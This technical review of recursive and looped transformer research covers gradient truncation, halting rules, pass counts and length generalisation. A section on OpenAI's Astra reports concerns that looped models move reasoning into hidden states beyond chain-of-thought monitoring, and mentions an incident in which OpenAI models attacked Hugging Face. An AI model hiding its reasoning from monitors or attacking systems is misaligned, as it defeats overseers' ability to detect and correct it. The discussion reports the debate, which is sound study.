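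ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests that changed one part of HRM at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The number of segments mattered far more. Allowing two segments instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it.

Much of that benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. Deep supervision therefore improved the network's first answer as well as its later corrections. This means that a gain from training with more segments does not prove that the network solves puzzles step by step.

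HRM's scores also depended on training on each puzzle's examples. During testing, it receives the new grid and a label for the puzzle, but not the examples. It learned what the label means from those examples during training. When HRM was trained only on the evaluation puzzles' examples, without the other 560 tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with the original 41%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly stores a solution for each puzzle in its weights.

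*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reported similar results for TRM. Replacing the puzzle label with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero, and the network reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle raised accuracy by almost 11 points. A high ARC-AGI score is therefore weak evidence that a recursive network has learned an iterative algorithm. Sudoku and mazes are better tests because all puzzles of each type share the same rules.

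### Testing the length of the gradient

HRM and TRM differ in many ways. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks in a common setup and varied one factor at a time. They used arithmetic puzzles to test how many steps the gradient should be sent back through. In these puzzles, the network sees the numbers and the final value and has to fill in the missing operators. For example, given 3, 4 and 2 in that order and a final value of 14, it should fill in + and then ×, because (3 + 4) × 2 = 14.

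Training values ran from 0 to 101, and the out-of-distribution test used values from 102 to 201. Each segment had four cycles of two fast updates and one slow update, all made by the same block. The researchers kept this computation fixed and changed only which updates received derivatives. The table gives the accuracy at the end of training.

| Cycles with derivatives | Fast updates per cycle with derivatives | Total calls with derivatives | Training range | Outside the range |
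|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 97.4% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 98.1% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 99.6% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 96.3% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 99.3% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 95.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 89.1% | 59.9% |

The two settings with six calls send gradients back through the same number of steps, yet one reached 71.2% accuracy outside the training range and the other 8.8%. Choosing the second network's best checkpoint by its score on that same test raises its accuracy only to 17.9%. Accuracy in the training range did not predict accuracy outside it, since the network that scored highest in that range was among the worst outside it.

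Shakhvalieva and colleagues conclude that an intermediate length is best, but the table shows only that the three longest gradients all did much better than the three shortest. The order among the better settings is uncertain because each result comes from a single random seed. Scores also varied widely within a run, and the 17.9% score fell to 8.8% at the next evaluation. Repeating the two six-call settings with several seeds would show whether the position of the derivatives matters as much as these results suggest.

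The test also does not measure length generalisation, because its expressions have three to eight numbers, as in training, and only the final values are larger.

### Batch size and stable states

Sending gradients back through more steps uses memory that could otherwise hold a larger batch. A common workaround is gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches in turn and combines their gradients before updating the weights. In principle, this should give nearly the same result as one large batch.

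Shakhvalieva and colleagues got different results when they split a batch into four smaller ones. They trained networks on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed local rule, to predict the grid after a given number of steps. With 8,192 examples processed together, accuracy on the out-of-distribution tests was 63.2%. With four batches of 2,048, it was 37.7%, and the average size of the gradient was about 170 times larger. The cause is unclear, but the same examples may have stayed in memory across the four small batches, so that each adjustment to the network drew on fewer different examples. A comparison of how many steps gradients are sent back through could be misleading if the batch size also changes.

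They also capped the change from each fast update at 70% of the current state's size, scaling down any larger change to that limit. A learned gate then sets how much of the change to apply, and normalisation controls the state's size. Noise and a dropout pattern that stays the same throughout the run make training more robust.

Adding the gate, gradient clipping, dropout and noise to a basic version mainly made results more consistent between runs. Over three seeds on the Game of Life, out-of-distribution accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 65.8%, but its standard deviation fell from 2.9 points to 0.13. On Sudoku, accuracy rose from 97.3% to 98.4% and the standard deviation fell from 1.06 to 0.21. These Sudoku networks trained on the full set of puzzles, so their scores are not comparable with those of networks trained on 1,000.

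### Whether the hierarchy matters

Shakhvalieva and colleagues found no consistent advantage in using separate fast and slow modules instead of one shared module with the same number of weights. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life. The Poggio Lab at MIT also describes a Sudoku comparison in which eight layers, run repeatedly as one block, did about as well as HRM's two modules.

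TRM already used a single network, but it kept separate answer and working states. Merging them had reduced its Sudoku-Extreme accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, showed that a single state can work if its parts change at different speeds. Each number in the state follows

s ← (1 − a)s + a × (the block's new output).

With a = 1, the number is replaced completely at every call. With a = 1/49, the slowest rate, it moves only about 2% of the way to its new value. The block uses the whole state, but the output layer reads only the slower half, so a result has to persist for many calls before it affects the answer much.

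This network, STRM, averaged 91.2% on Sudoku-Extreme over two seeds, compared with 77.3% for TRM under similar training. It scored 55.0% without the averaging and 81.9% with one shared rate. Both designs send derivatives through 7 of 21 calls per segment, so how far back the gradients go doesn't explain the difference. The two states in HRM and TRM seem to have helped by making the answer change slowly, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training puzzles.

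The comparison also shows how misleading a single result can be. TRM's two runs ended at 70.0% and 84.6%, although their best checkpoints scored 88.4% and 88.1%. Glass and colleagues found that the solution paths in the original maze training data had been rotated and reflected without applying the rule for choosing between equally short paths. After they corrected this, TRM's average best score was 94.5%, up from the published 85.3%.

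Other successors keep TRM's training unchanged but run the network differently. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) found that many wrong answers came from runs stuck in one region of the state space. It added random noise to the state in many parallel runs and used the network's stopping signal to pick an answer, which raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.3% to 98.8%. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, only 8 of 100 noisy runs reached the right answer. The network therefore often has a usable update but can't reach the solution from its usual starting state.

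### Fewer steps or shorter gradients

Truncation saves computation as well as memory, because sending derivatives back through a step costs about twice as much as running it forward. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, tested how best to spend that saving in nearly 600 training runs of looped language models. They varied the number of passes T and the number B that receive derivatives, then fitted a formula for how much larger the repeated block would have to be to do as well in a single pass:

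exp[1.11 × (1 − T⁻⁰·²⁴ B⁻¹·⁰²)].

If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation and a backward pass takes 2, eight passes with derivatives through only the last two take 8 + 2 × 2 = 12 units. The formula estimates that the block is then equivalent to one 2.18 times its size. Four passes with derivatives through all of them also take 12 units, but the estimate rises to 2.50 times. Runs with matched computation confirmed the advantage of using fewer passes and sending derivatives through all of them.

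Truncation can still be the better choice if the number of passes is fixed in advance, because the computation it saves can go towards a larger model and more training text. This helps explain why earlier comparisons favoured it.

These results are good evidence about training language models on a fixed budget, but they do not apply directly to iterative algorithms. A language model can often work with fewer passes, whereas a maze network needs enough steps for information to cross the maze. When a problem needs hundreds of steps, full backpropagation may take too much memory or compute, and truncation may be the only practical option.

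The TRM result shows that sending gradients back through very few steps can hurt performance on puzzles, and the arithmetic results suggest that it matters which steps the gradient passes through, as well as how many. Neither experiment tests whether sending gradients back through more steps helps a network keep working for more steps than it ran in training. This question also matters for graph search, where truncating the gradient can affect whether a network marks nodes as reached too early.

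## Looped transformers and how many passes to run

Truncation makes long runs affordable, but someone still has to decide how long a run should be. A looped transformer repeats one block of transformer layers, and each run through the block is a pass. The transformer keeps one vector for every token of its input, such as a digit, a symbol or a piece of a word. In each layer, attention lets tokens collect information from other tokens, and a small network then updates each vector. If h⁽ᵗ⁾ holds all the vectors after t passes through the block B, and e holds the vectors of the original input, the update is

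h⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = B(h⁽ᵗ⁾ + e).

Adding e at every pass is input recall. A simpler version starts from h⁽⁰⁾ = e and repeats h⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = B(h⁽ᵗ⁾).

Unlike a convolution, attention can carry information across a long input in one pass, so distance alone does not set a minimum number of passes. The number needed depends on how many operations must happen in sequence and how many of them the trained block completes per pass. Each pass updates every token at once, and Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) warn in *Beyond the Training Horizon* that one pass need not correspond to one step of the task.

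### Tying the passes to the input length

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, set the number of passes equal to the length of the input. During training, they compare the output with the right answer only after the last pass.

Binary addition shows why such a rule makes sense. One procedure adds two numbers column by column without carrying, and writes the carries in a second row, one place to the left. The two rows have the same total as the original numbers, so the procedure can repeat until no carries are left. For 11 + 01 (3 + 1 in decimal), the steps are as follows:

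| Pass | Sum without carries | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 011 | 001 |
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

Numbers of n digits need at most n + 1 passes. Fan and colleagues wrote loops of this kind for addition, copying and parity in a restricted programming language. Transformers tend to learn programs in this language in a form that works on longer inputs. The network is not given these programs, but the same block has to produce the answer to an 11-digit problem after 11 passes and the answer to a 12-digit problem after 12. This favours a step that makes steady progress over one that works only for a particular number of passes.

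The looped transformers were trained on inputs of fewer than 20 symbols. On parity, they stayed nearly perfect beyond 40 digits. On addition and copying, they were still almost perfect at 10 symbols past the training limit. Ordinary transformers trained to predict one token at a time failed at that length, although they were 20 times as deep as the looped block. Input recall helped most on addition, counting the 1s in a string, and listing the distinct symbols in a sequence.

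These scores come from running the prescribed number of passes. Without that number, the network can run up to a maximum and keep its most confident output. On addition, copying, multiplication and distinct symbols, the output stayed correct for some passes after the network solved the problem, so choosing a pass for each input worked almost as well as using the prescribed number. On parity and counting, the output did not settle, and choosing a pass for each input worked less well.

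The scheme is also less reliable than those scores suggest. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, repeated it with the same kind of network, using 32 random seeds for addition and 18 for each other task. They also trained on inputs shorter than 20 symbols, and tested at lengths from 20 to 60. On addition, average accuracy reached 90% only at length 20, even when they used the right answers to pick the best pass for each input. Fan and colleagues report far higher accuracy for 30 digits, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

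Kuo and colleagues suspect that the rule itself causes part of the trouble, because a network trained with the number of passes always equal to the length can come to depend on that match. They tried adding a random number between −5 and 5 to the number of passes in training. They also tried learning the number of passes, using a small output layer that samples it and is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for low loss. The table gives the average accuracy at lengths 20 to 60, with the number of passes set by each method.

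| Task | Always 20 passes | n passes | n ± 5 passes | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17.8% | 14.3% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Nested brackets | 51.8% | 34.2% | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| Distinct symbols | 24.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Copying | 33.0% | 43.8% | 54.4% | 41.3% |

Random variation beat the strict rule on every task. It also made training runs more consistent. On addition, the standard deviation between runs fell from 9.9 points to 5.9, and the learned scheme lowered it to 2.7. On copying, the learned scheme's runs agreed closely with one another but performed worse than those with random variation.

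### Sampling the passes in training

Tying the number of passes to length requires knowing how much work each problem takes. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random number of passes, between 2 and 8, for each training batch, regardless of how hard its problems are. At test time, the user can choose any number of passes.

The task is to combine stored facts. Completing "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" takes two lookups, or hops, first from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The artificial version has 200 entities and 10 relations. The input includes a starting entity and a list of relations, but not the 2,000 facts that link the entities, so the network has to store them in its weights. Training begins with single facts and two-hop questions and adds a hop whenever accuracy on the current level reaches 95%.

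A better network gets further in this curriculum, so it also trains on harder data. To separate the effect of the network from the effect of the data, Kohli and colleagues trained several networks on the same questions of up to 12 hops and tested them on questions of up to 24.

| Passes in training | Hops reached with extra passes |
|---|---|
| Always 6 | 14 |
| Always 8 | 19 |
| Random, 2 to 8 | 19 |

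On equal data, sampling the number of passes did no better than always running 8. The largest number of passes in training seems to matter more than sampling. But sampling did help the network learn harder questions. When each network followed the curriculum as far as it could, the one with 8 fixed passes learned 16-hop questions and extrapolated to 24, while the one with sampled passes got more than 90% of 22-hop questions right during training. The network with sampled passes needed over 1.3 million updates to master four hops, but few more to reach 19.

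Without more passes at test time than in training, every network struggled on questions harder than its training data. Running longer did not help networks trained with four passes or fewer. A network that answers 12-hop questions in 8 passes must complete more than one lookup in some passes, which its four layers make possible.

The sampled network stopped improving on unfamiliar depths beyond 15 passes. Neither a larger block nor more training passes consistently raised the ratio between the deepest questions a network could answer and the deepest it had learned. Input recall, which helped so much on mazes, did not prevent overthinking here. The results also depended on the starting weights. Kohli and colleagues set some of them to zero, so that a pass initially leaves the state unchanged. With ordinary starting weights, five runs of one design ranged from no benefit from extra passes to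 a clear and stable one.

Results were much better on an early version of the data, where networks trained on up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced parts of the hidden state during a run, they found that only the last few relations affected the answer. This can happen when a relation maps many entities to the same one, because paths from different starting points then merge and the starting point no longer affects the answer. They removed this shortcut by rebuilding the data so that each relation maps no two entities to the same one.

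Liang and colleagues trained networks with both schemes on inputs of up to 12 tokens. The two kinds of network learned different internal procedures, but both worked on somewhat longer inputs and became unreliable on much longer ones.

### Stopping when the output settles

One way to choose the number of passes is to stop when the state or output barely changes from one pass to the next. Geiping and colleagues compare the output probabilities from successive passes using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

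The output can stop changing before the network has chosen an answer. For example, it might give two candidate answers a probability of 0.5 each on two passes in a row. The divergence is then zero, so the rule stops the run. Kohli and colleagues found that the rule often stopped too early in this way. They added a second condition, that the entropy of the output (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) must also be low. With the combined rule, the network gave better answers and ran more passes on questions with more hops.

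Waiting for the hidden state to settle can waste passes. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested several stopping rules on one network trained on modular arithmetic with at most six passes. Stopping as soon as the top answer's probability was high enough took 1.26 passes on average and kept accuracy at 100%. Stopping when the hidden state had nearly stopped moving took 5.80 passes, and checking for this made the network slower than running all six. A state that ends in a repeating cycle never triggers this second rule.

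### Learning when to stop

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) introduced a halting unit trained with the rest of the network. After each pass, the unit reads the state and outputs a halting value between 0 and 1. The run stops once these values add up to at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. For example, halting values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 stop the run at the third pass. Each pass is weighted by its halting value, except the last, which gets whatever weight brings the total to 1.

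| Pass | Halting value | Running total | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The result is a blend of all three states, 0.1s₁ + 0.3s₂ + 0.6s₃. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) compares the method to a while loop that gradient descent can train.

To discourage long runs, training adds a small constant times the ponder cost, which is the number of passes plus the last pass's weight. Here the last weight is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the ponder cost is 3.6. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) explains that gradient descent cannot lower the number of passes directly, because that number is constant except where it jumps. Gradient descent can only shrink the last weight by raising the earlier halting values, until the run stops sooner and the ponder cost drops abruptly. For example,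 with ε = 0.01 and the first halting value still at 0.1, a second value of 0.889 leads to a third pass and a ponder cost of 3.011, while 0.890 stops the run after two passes with a ponder cost of 2.9.

*PonderNet* (2021) uses probabilities instead. Its halting value λₜ is the chance of stopping at pass t if the run has got that far, so the chance of stopping exactly there is

pₜ = λₜ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₜ₋₁).

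The same values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 now give 0.1, then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441, which leaves 0.189 for later passes. If three passes is the maximum, the third takes all the remaining 0.63, and the expected number of passes is 2.53. The training loss is

Σₜ pₜLₜ + β × KL(p, prior),

where Lₜ is the loss of the answer after pass t. The second term pulls the stopping probabilities towards a fixed distribution, called the prior, that favours early stops, and β sets how strongly.

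PonderNet scores each pass's answer separately, while adaptive computation time scores only their weighted average. Suppose the right answer is 1 and two equally weighted passes output 0 and 2. The average is 1, so its loss is zero even though both answers are wrong. PonderNet would penalise both. The difference matters when the network has to stop early and use the state from a single pass.

### Whether a network needs to learn when to stop

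The best evidence for learned halting is in Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee's *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (2026). They trained one-layer looped transformers on decimal addition with PonderNet's loss, writing the digits in reverse so that carries move in the order the digits are written. The networks got more than 99% of sums right at up to 1.8 times the longest training length, and they ran more passes for longer answers. A version that always ran 40 passes also learned the training lengths of up to 20 digits but did far worse on 21 to 30 digits.

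That comparison uses a single run of the fixed version. Removing the halting unit also removed the loss that scores the answer after every pass, so either change could explain the result.

Popescu and colleagues compared learned halting with a simple stopping rule on a modular arithmetic task, in which the network evaluates expressions of up to ten operations, modulo 23. Some networks learned when to halt during training. Others were trained with a fixed loss weight for each pass, the same for every input, and at test time stopped once the best answer's score exceeded the runner-up's by a set margin. When the loss weights favoured early passes, the simple rule needed 1.38 passes on average to reach 95% accuracy and 1.55 to reach 99%. The learned halting units needed 2.80 or 3.58 passes to reach 95%, depending on their size, and never reached 98%.

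Learning to halt damaged the states that the halting unit had to choose from. Popescu and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted new halting units to them. The new units worked well on networks trained with fixed weights but brought no improvement on networks trained with halting, so the problem was not that the original units were too weak.

*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) gives a likely reason, in a study of language models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and at most eight passes. PonderNet weights the loss at each pass by the probability of stopping there, so a pass that the halting unit rarely chooses gets little training. That pass stays poor, and the unit tends to keep avoiding it. With a weak prior, the models ran more than six of their eight passes even under a very lenient stopping rule. A prior ten times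 as strong broke this cycle by forcing early passes to share in the training, which fixed loss weights do without a halting unit.

Models trained on a blend of all passes failed in another way. Their halting units predicted an average of under four passes, but the models ran 7.6 to 7.9 passes when set to stop once the accumulated probability reached 90%. Such a gap is possible because a late pass can hold enough probability to delay stopping while the average stays low. For example, if the expected number of passes is 3.7 but the eighth pass has 18% of the probability, the total can't reach 90% before the eighth pass.

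Even a well-trained halting unit may save little computing time. Servers usually generate many texts together, and each batch has to wait for its slowest token. In Wu and colleagues' best models, tokens needed about three passes on average, but a batch of 32 texts needed 4.4 to 4.7. A model without halting was almost as good when it ran that many passes for every token.

Most of this evidence suggests that scoring answers after several different numbers of passes helps, and that learning when to stop is often unnecessary. The learned scheme of Kuo and colleagues is a partial exception, because it beat random variation on three of four tasks. Unlike PonderNet, it scores only the pass it draws, at full weight. Popescu and colleagues measured savings mainly within the training range, so their result is weaker evidence on whether a learned rule helps on longer problems.

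### What language models gain from extra passes

Developers train general language models to predict text, not to copy a named algorithm. They have no digit count or hop count to determine how many passes a sentence needs, and no reference procedure that specifies what each pass should do. Results from toy tasks therefore apply only partly to general language models. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, where every entity has its own token and the questions contain no varied wording or irrelevant detail.

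Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, runs 32 passes. Geiping and colleagues call it a proof of concept because it comes from a single large training run. They report that it settles faster in some contexts than in others, and that extra passes dramatically improved its performance on reasoning tasks. However, extra passes ruined its accuracy on the simple carrying task.

Ouro, a later family of models, uses far fewer passes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, each run for four passes, match ordinary models with up to 12 billion. In controlled experiments, looping made the models better at using the knowledge they stored but did not increase how much they stored. This fits the multi-hop results, where a looped network can use the same stored fact at any pass.

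Ouro also has a halting unit. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes how developers trained it in two stages. They first trained it together with the model, with a bonus for spreading the stopping probabilities over all four passes. They then froze the model and trained the unit alone to judge whether one more pass would lower the loss. Popescu and colleagues compared this unit with simple stopping rules on six benchmarks and both model sizes. The best simple rule was more accurate in 5 of the 12 comparisons and used fewer passes in 7, including 3 in which it was also more accurate. Many of the differences were small, so neither approach has a clear advantage.

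The same tests suggest that Ouro's later passes often add little. On four benchmarks, the smaller model lost between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points of accuracy when the halting unit cut the average number of passes from four to between 2.5 and 3.2. Running three passes on every input might lose more accuracy, because the unit is meant to save passes where they are least useful.

Training models separately for each number of passes gives a cleaner comparison. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) did this with a four-layer block looped between 1 and 12 times. Accuracy followed a simple scaling law, and on basic reasoning exercises more loops helped 1.19 times as much as more separate layers. On general text, the gains leveled off sooner. Wu and colleagues found that a 140-million-parameter model trained for three passes was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse at predicting text than one trained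 for eight, compared with a gap of 0.24 between their smallest and largest models. But bits per byte averages over all tokens, and few of them depend on a long chain of reasoning, so it could hide larger gains on those few.

Extra passes also use computation that could be used in other ways. A block that runs four times has the weights of one block but takes as much computation as four separate blocks. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that developers should compare the larger Ouro model with an ordinary one of about 2.6 × 4 = 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. By that standard, the main benefit of Ouro's matching models of up to 12 billion parameters is that it needs less memory.

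Their own model, Loopie, runs only two passes, and it repeats each layer before moving on to the next instead of repeating the whole stack. They report that it substantially outperforms an ordinary model given the same training time. In that time, however, Loopie did about 1.4 times as much calculation in its layers, because storing fewer layers freed memory and made the hardware more efficient. The result is useful to anyone who pays for hardware by the hour, but it does not show that running each layer twice beats having twice as many layers at equal computation.

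### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

In September 2026, the number of passes became a public concern about AI safety. Kahn (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI had looped part of its new Astra model. The Information had broken the story a few days earlier.

Developers read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out as text before it answers, to catch unwanted behaviour. Critics feared that a looped model would do more of its reasoning in hidden states, which nobody can read directly. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* gives this fear some basis, since it argues that looped models can simulate chain-of-thought reasoning internally.

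Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

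Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring may well get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki also said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he did not deny that the model uses recurrence.

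The depth figure is a relevant answer because depth limits how many dependent operations a model can complete before it has to write something down. In a looped model, each layer counts again at every pass, so the larger Ouro model, with 48 layers and four passes, is 192 layers deep. A model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 would still have to write out much of a long argument. But the figure doesn't show how many passes Astra runs, and a limit on hidden computation doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is complete. The figure also doesn't resolve the worry about precedent, since later models could loop more.

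Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. A few days after the model was released as GPT-6 Astra, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (9 September 2026) still described the accounts of its design as rumours.

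## Testing on larger and longer problems

Larger problems do not always take more steps, so a test of length generalisation has to control the number of steps directly. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) does this by counting hops. A model that wrote out its reasoning did well on questions of 3 to 6 hops, the range used in training, but came last of five on those of 7 to 12.

### Size, depth and density

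Breadth-first search takes one step for each hop from the source to the farthest node. The number of hops is called the depth here. Random graphs stay shallow as they grow. If each node has 15 neighbours, a search can reach about 15 nodes in one hop, 225 in two and over 3,000 in three.

The table compares three kinds of test graph from the SALSA-CLRS benchmark with two that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi built. Delaunay graphs join nearby points on a plane into triangles. A clique is a group of nodes that are all neighbours of each other. The chains link cliques of 16 nodes end to end.

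| Graphs | Nodes | Average neighbours | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, small | 16 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Random, large | 800 | 15.1 | 4.1 |
| Delaunay | 800 | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| Mazes | 1,024 | 2.0 | 402.9 |
| Chains of 64 cliques | 1,024 | 15.2 | 76.6 |

Going from 16 to 800 nodes makes a random graph 50 times larger but adds only 1.5 hops, so a network could pass a test on the larger graph without running a long search. It could also fail for a reason unrelated to search length, because the number of neighbours per node more than doubles.

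*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* separated the effects of graph size and density on CLRS by using graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. Performance on depth-first search fell more when the graphs were larger, while performance on Floyd–Warshall and minimum spanning tree algorithms fell more when nodes had more neighbours. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) suggests a complementary test for path-finding, using graphs about the same size as those in training but with a much larger diameter.

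### How errors compound

If each step has an independent probability p of being correct and nothing repairs mistakes, the probability that all t steps are correct is pᵗ.

| Accuracy per step | 12 steps | 60 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 88.6% | 54.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 98.8% | 94.2% | 36.8% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 90.5% |

At 12 steps, the networks in the last two rows differ by about one percentage point, which a test on a few hundred problems could easily miss. At 1,000 steps, one of them fails on most problems and the other solves nine in ten.

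In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a run can last about ln s / ln p steps before its chance of success drops to s. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 693 steps when p is 0.999 and 6,931 when p is 0.9999, so removing nine-tenths of the errors allows a run ten times as long.

Errors also compound across the parts of a single state. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed local rule. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) gave networks eight frames of an 8 by 8 grid and had them predict the next eight, which contain 512 cells. If each cell were right 99.9% of the time and errors were independent, about two in five of these eight-frame predictions would still contain a mistake.

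A convolutional network in their tests got 96.3% of cells right, but only 18.9% of its runs were free of errors. If the errors had been independent, almost every run would have contained at least one, so they must have been concentrated in some of the runs. Per-run accuracy therefore cannot be calculated from per-cell accuracy alone, and a test should report both.

The assumption that p is constant often fails too. Sinha and colleagues asked language models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Accuracy at each turn fell as the run went on, and fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the history. The planted errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long puzzles clustered on a few hard steps. Average accuracy over mostly easy steps is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on problems with more hard steps,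 such as sums with long carries.

### Whether small errors shrink

The formula also assumes that mistakes are permanent. But a hidden state can be slightly wrong while the output is still right, and later updates may shrink the error before it changes the output.

Suppose a network tracks parity with a single number, +1 for even and −1 for odd. Two 1s in a row flip the parity twice, so together they must leave both states unchanged. If the combined effect of the two steps is affine, of the form h → ah + b, then a + b = 1 and −a + b = −1. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so an error of 0.1 before the two steps is still 0.1 after them. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove more generally that an affine network that tracks its states exactly cannot shrink errors in the directions that separate those states.

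Now suppose that the state also moves 0.01 closer to the midpoint at every step. The output stays right for 99 steps and becomes unreadable at step 100. This collapse is sudden, unlike the gradual decline that pᵗ predicts, and a 60-step test would not detect it.

Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 items and tested them on up to 1,000. Two networks with non-affine updates kept at least 90% accuracy to the end on parity and two harder tasks. The affine networks varied. One called Negative Mamba lasted to 1,000 on parity but only to 100 or 200, depending on its number of layers, when it had to track the order of three objects. These figures come from the best of many settings and three seeds, so a typical run may do worse. (A seed is the number that sets a run's random choices, such as its starting weights.)

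Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, give an example of how shrinking errors helps. They trained looped transformers on Rule 30, a chaotic automaton in which each cell takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. Each pass had to advance a row of 64 cells by one step. They trained on 1 to 12 steps and checked only the last row. A wrong row almost never turns back into the right one, so the network has to remove errors in its hidden state before they flip a cell.

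All five networks of the plain design fitted the training range, but the last step at which they got 95% of rows entirely right was between 18 and 31. By step 60 they got none right. Kavuncu and Hafez then multiplied the carried state by 0.9 at every pass and changed nothing else. With this change, all five networks still met the 95% mark at step 60, with 99.6% of rows right on average. A small disturbance shrank by half in 6 passes, compared with 39 for the plain design. Adding the same decay to a design with gates worked in only two of five seeds.

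Kavuncu and Hafez also checked whether each row followed correctly from the network's own previous row, even when the previous row was wrong. This distinguishes a network that makes one error and then keeps applying the rule from one that no longer applies it. After a disturbance large enough to cause wrong cells, 52% of runs with the decay returned to applying Rule 30 correctly, compared with 8% of runs without it.

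### Premature floods in breadth-first search

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found a failure that appears only on deep test graphs, and in some networks only on graphs that are also dense. They trained a graph network to run breadth-first search on 6,000 random graphs of at most 16 nodes. None of the graphs was more than eight hops deep, and 99% were at most five. The hint at each step was the set of nodes reached so far. The network received its hidden state, its own record of reached nodes, and each node's number of neighbours divided by eight. Breadth-first search does not need this last input, but many graph networks have one like it.

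They trained the network with 23 seeds under full backpropagation, then with the same 23 seeds and the hidden state detached after each step, so that no gradient passed to earlier steps. The hardest tests were chains of 32 and 64 cliques. Seventeen of the 23 networks trained with full backpropagation got every graph right, compared with all 23 trained with the state detached.

In all six failures, the search was exact for a while, and then the network marked distant nodes as reached before the search had got there. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood. One network was exact until step 16, and by step 17 it had marked every node as reached. On the longest chains, the six networks marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early and none too late. Such errors can corrupt the answer, because a node's parent depends on when the search reaches it.

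All six networks nevertheless reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. Of the 61,200 nodes in those graphs, only 156 remained to be reached after step five, so a network that floods later than that performs almost as well in training as one that doesn't flood.

#### Floods set off by an unusual input

All 23 networks were perfect on mazes averaging 403 hops under either training method, so depth alone did not cause the floods. The researchers then changed the inputs or hidden states of the six flooding networks without retraining them.

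| Change | Result in the six networks |
|---|---|
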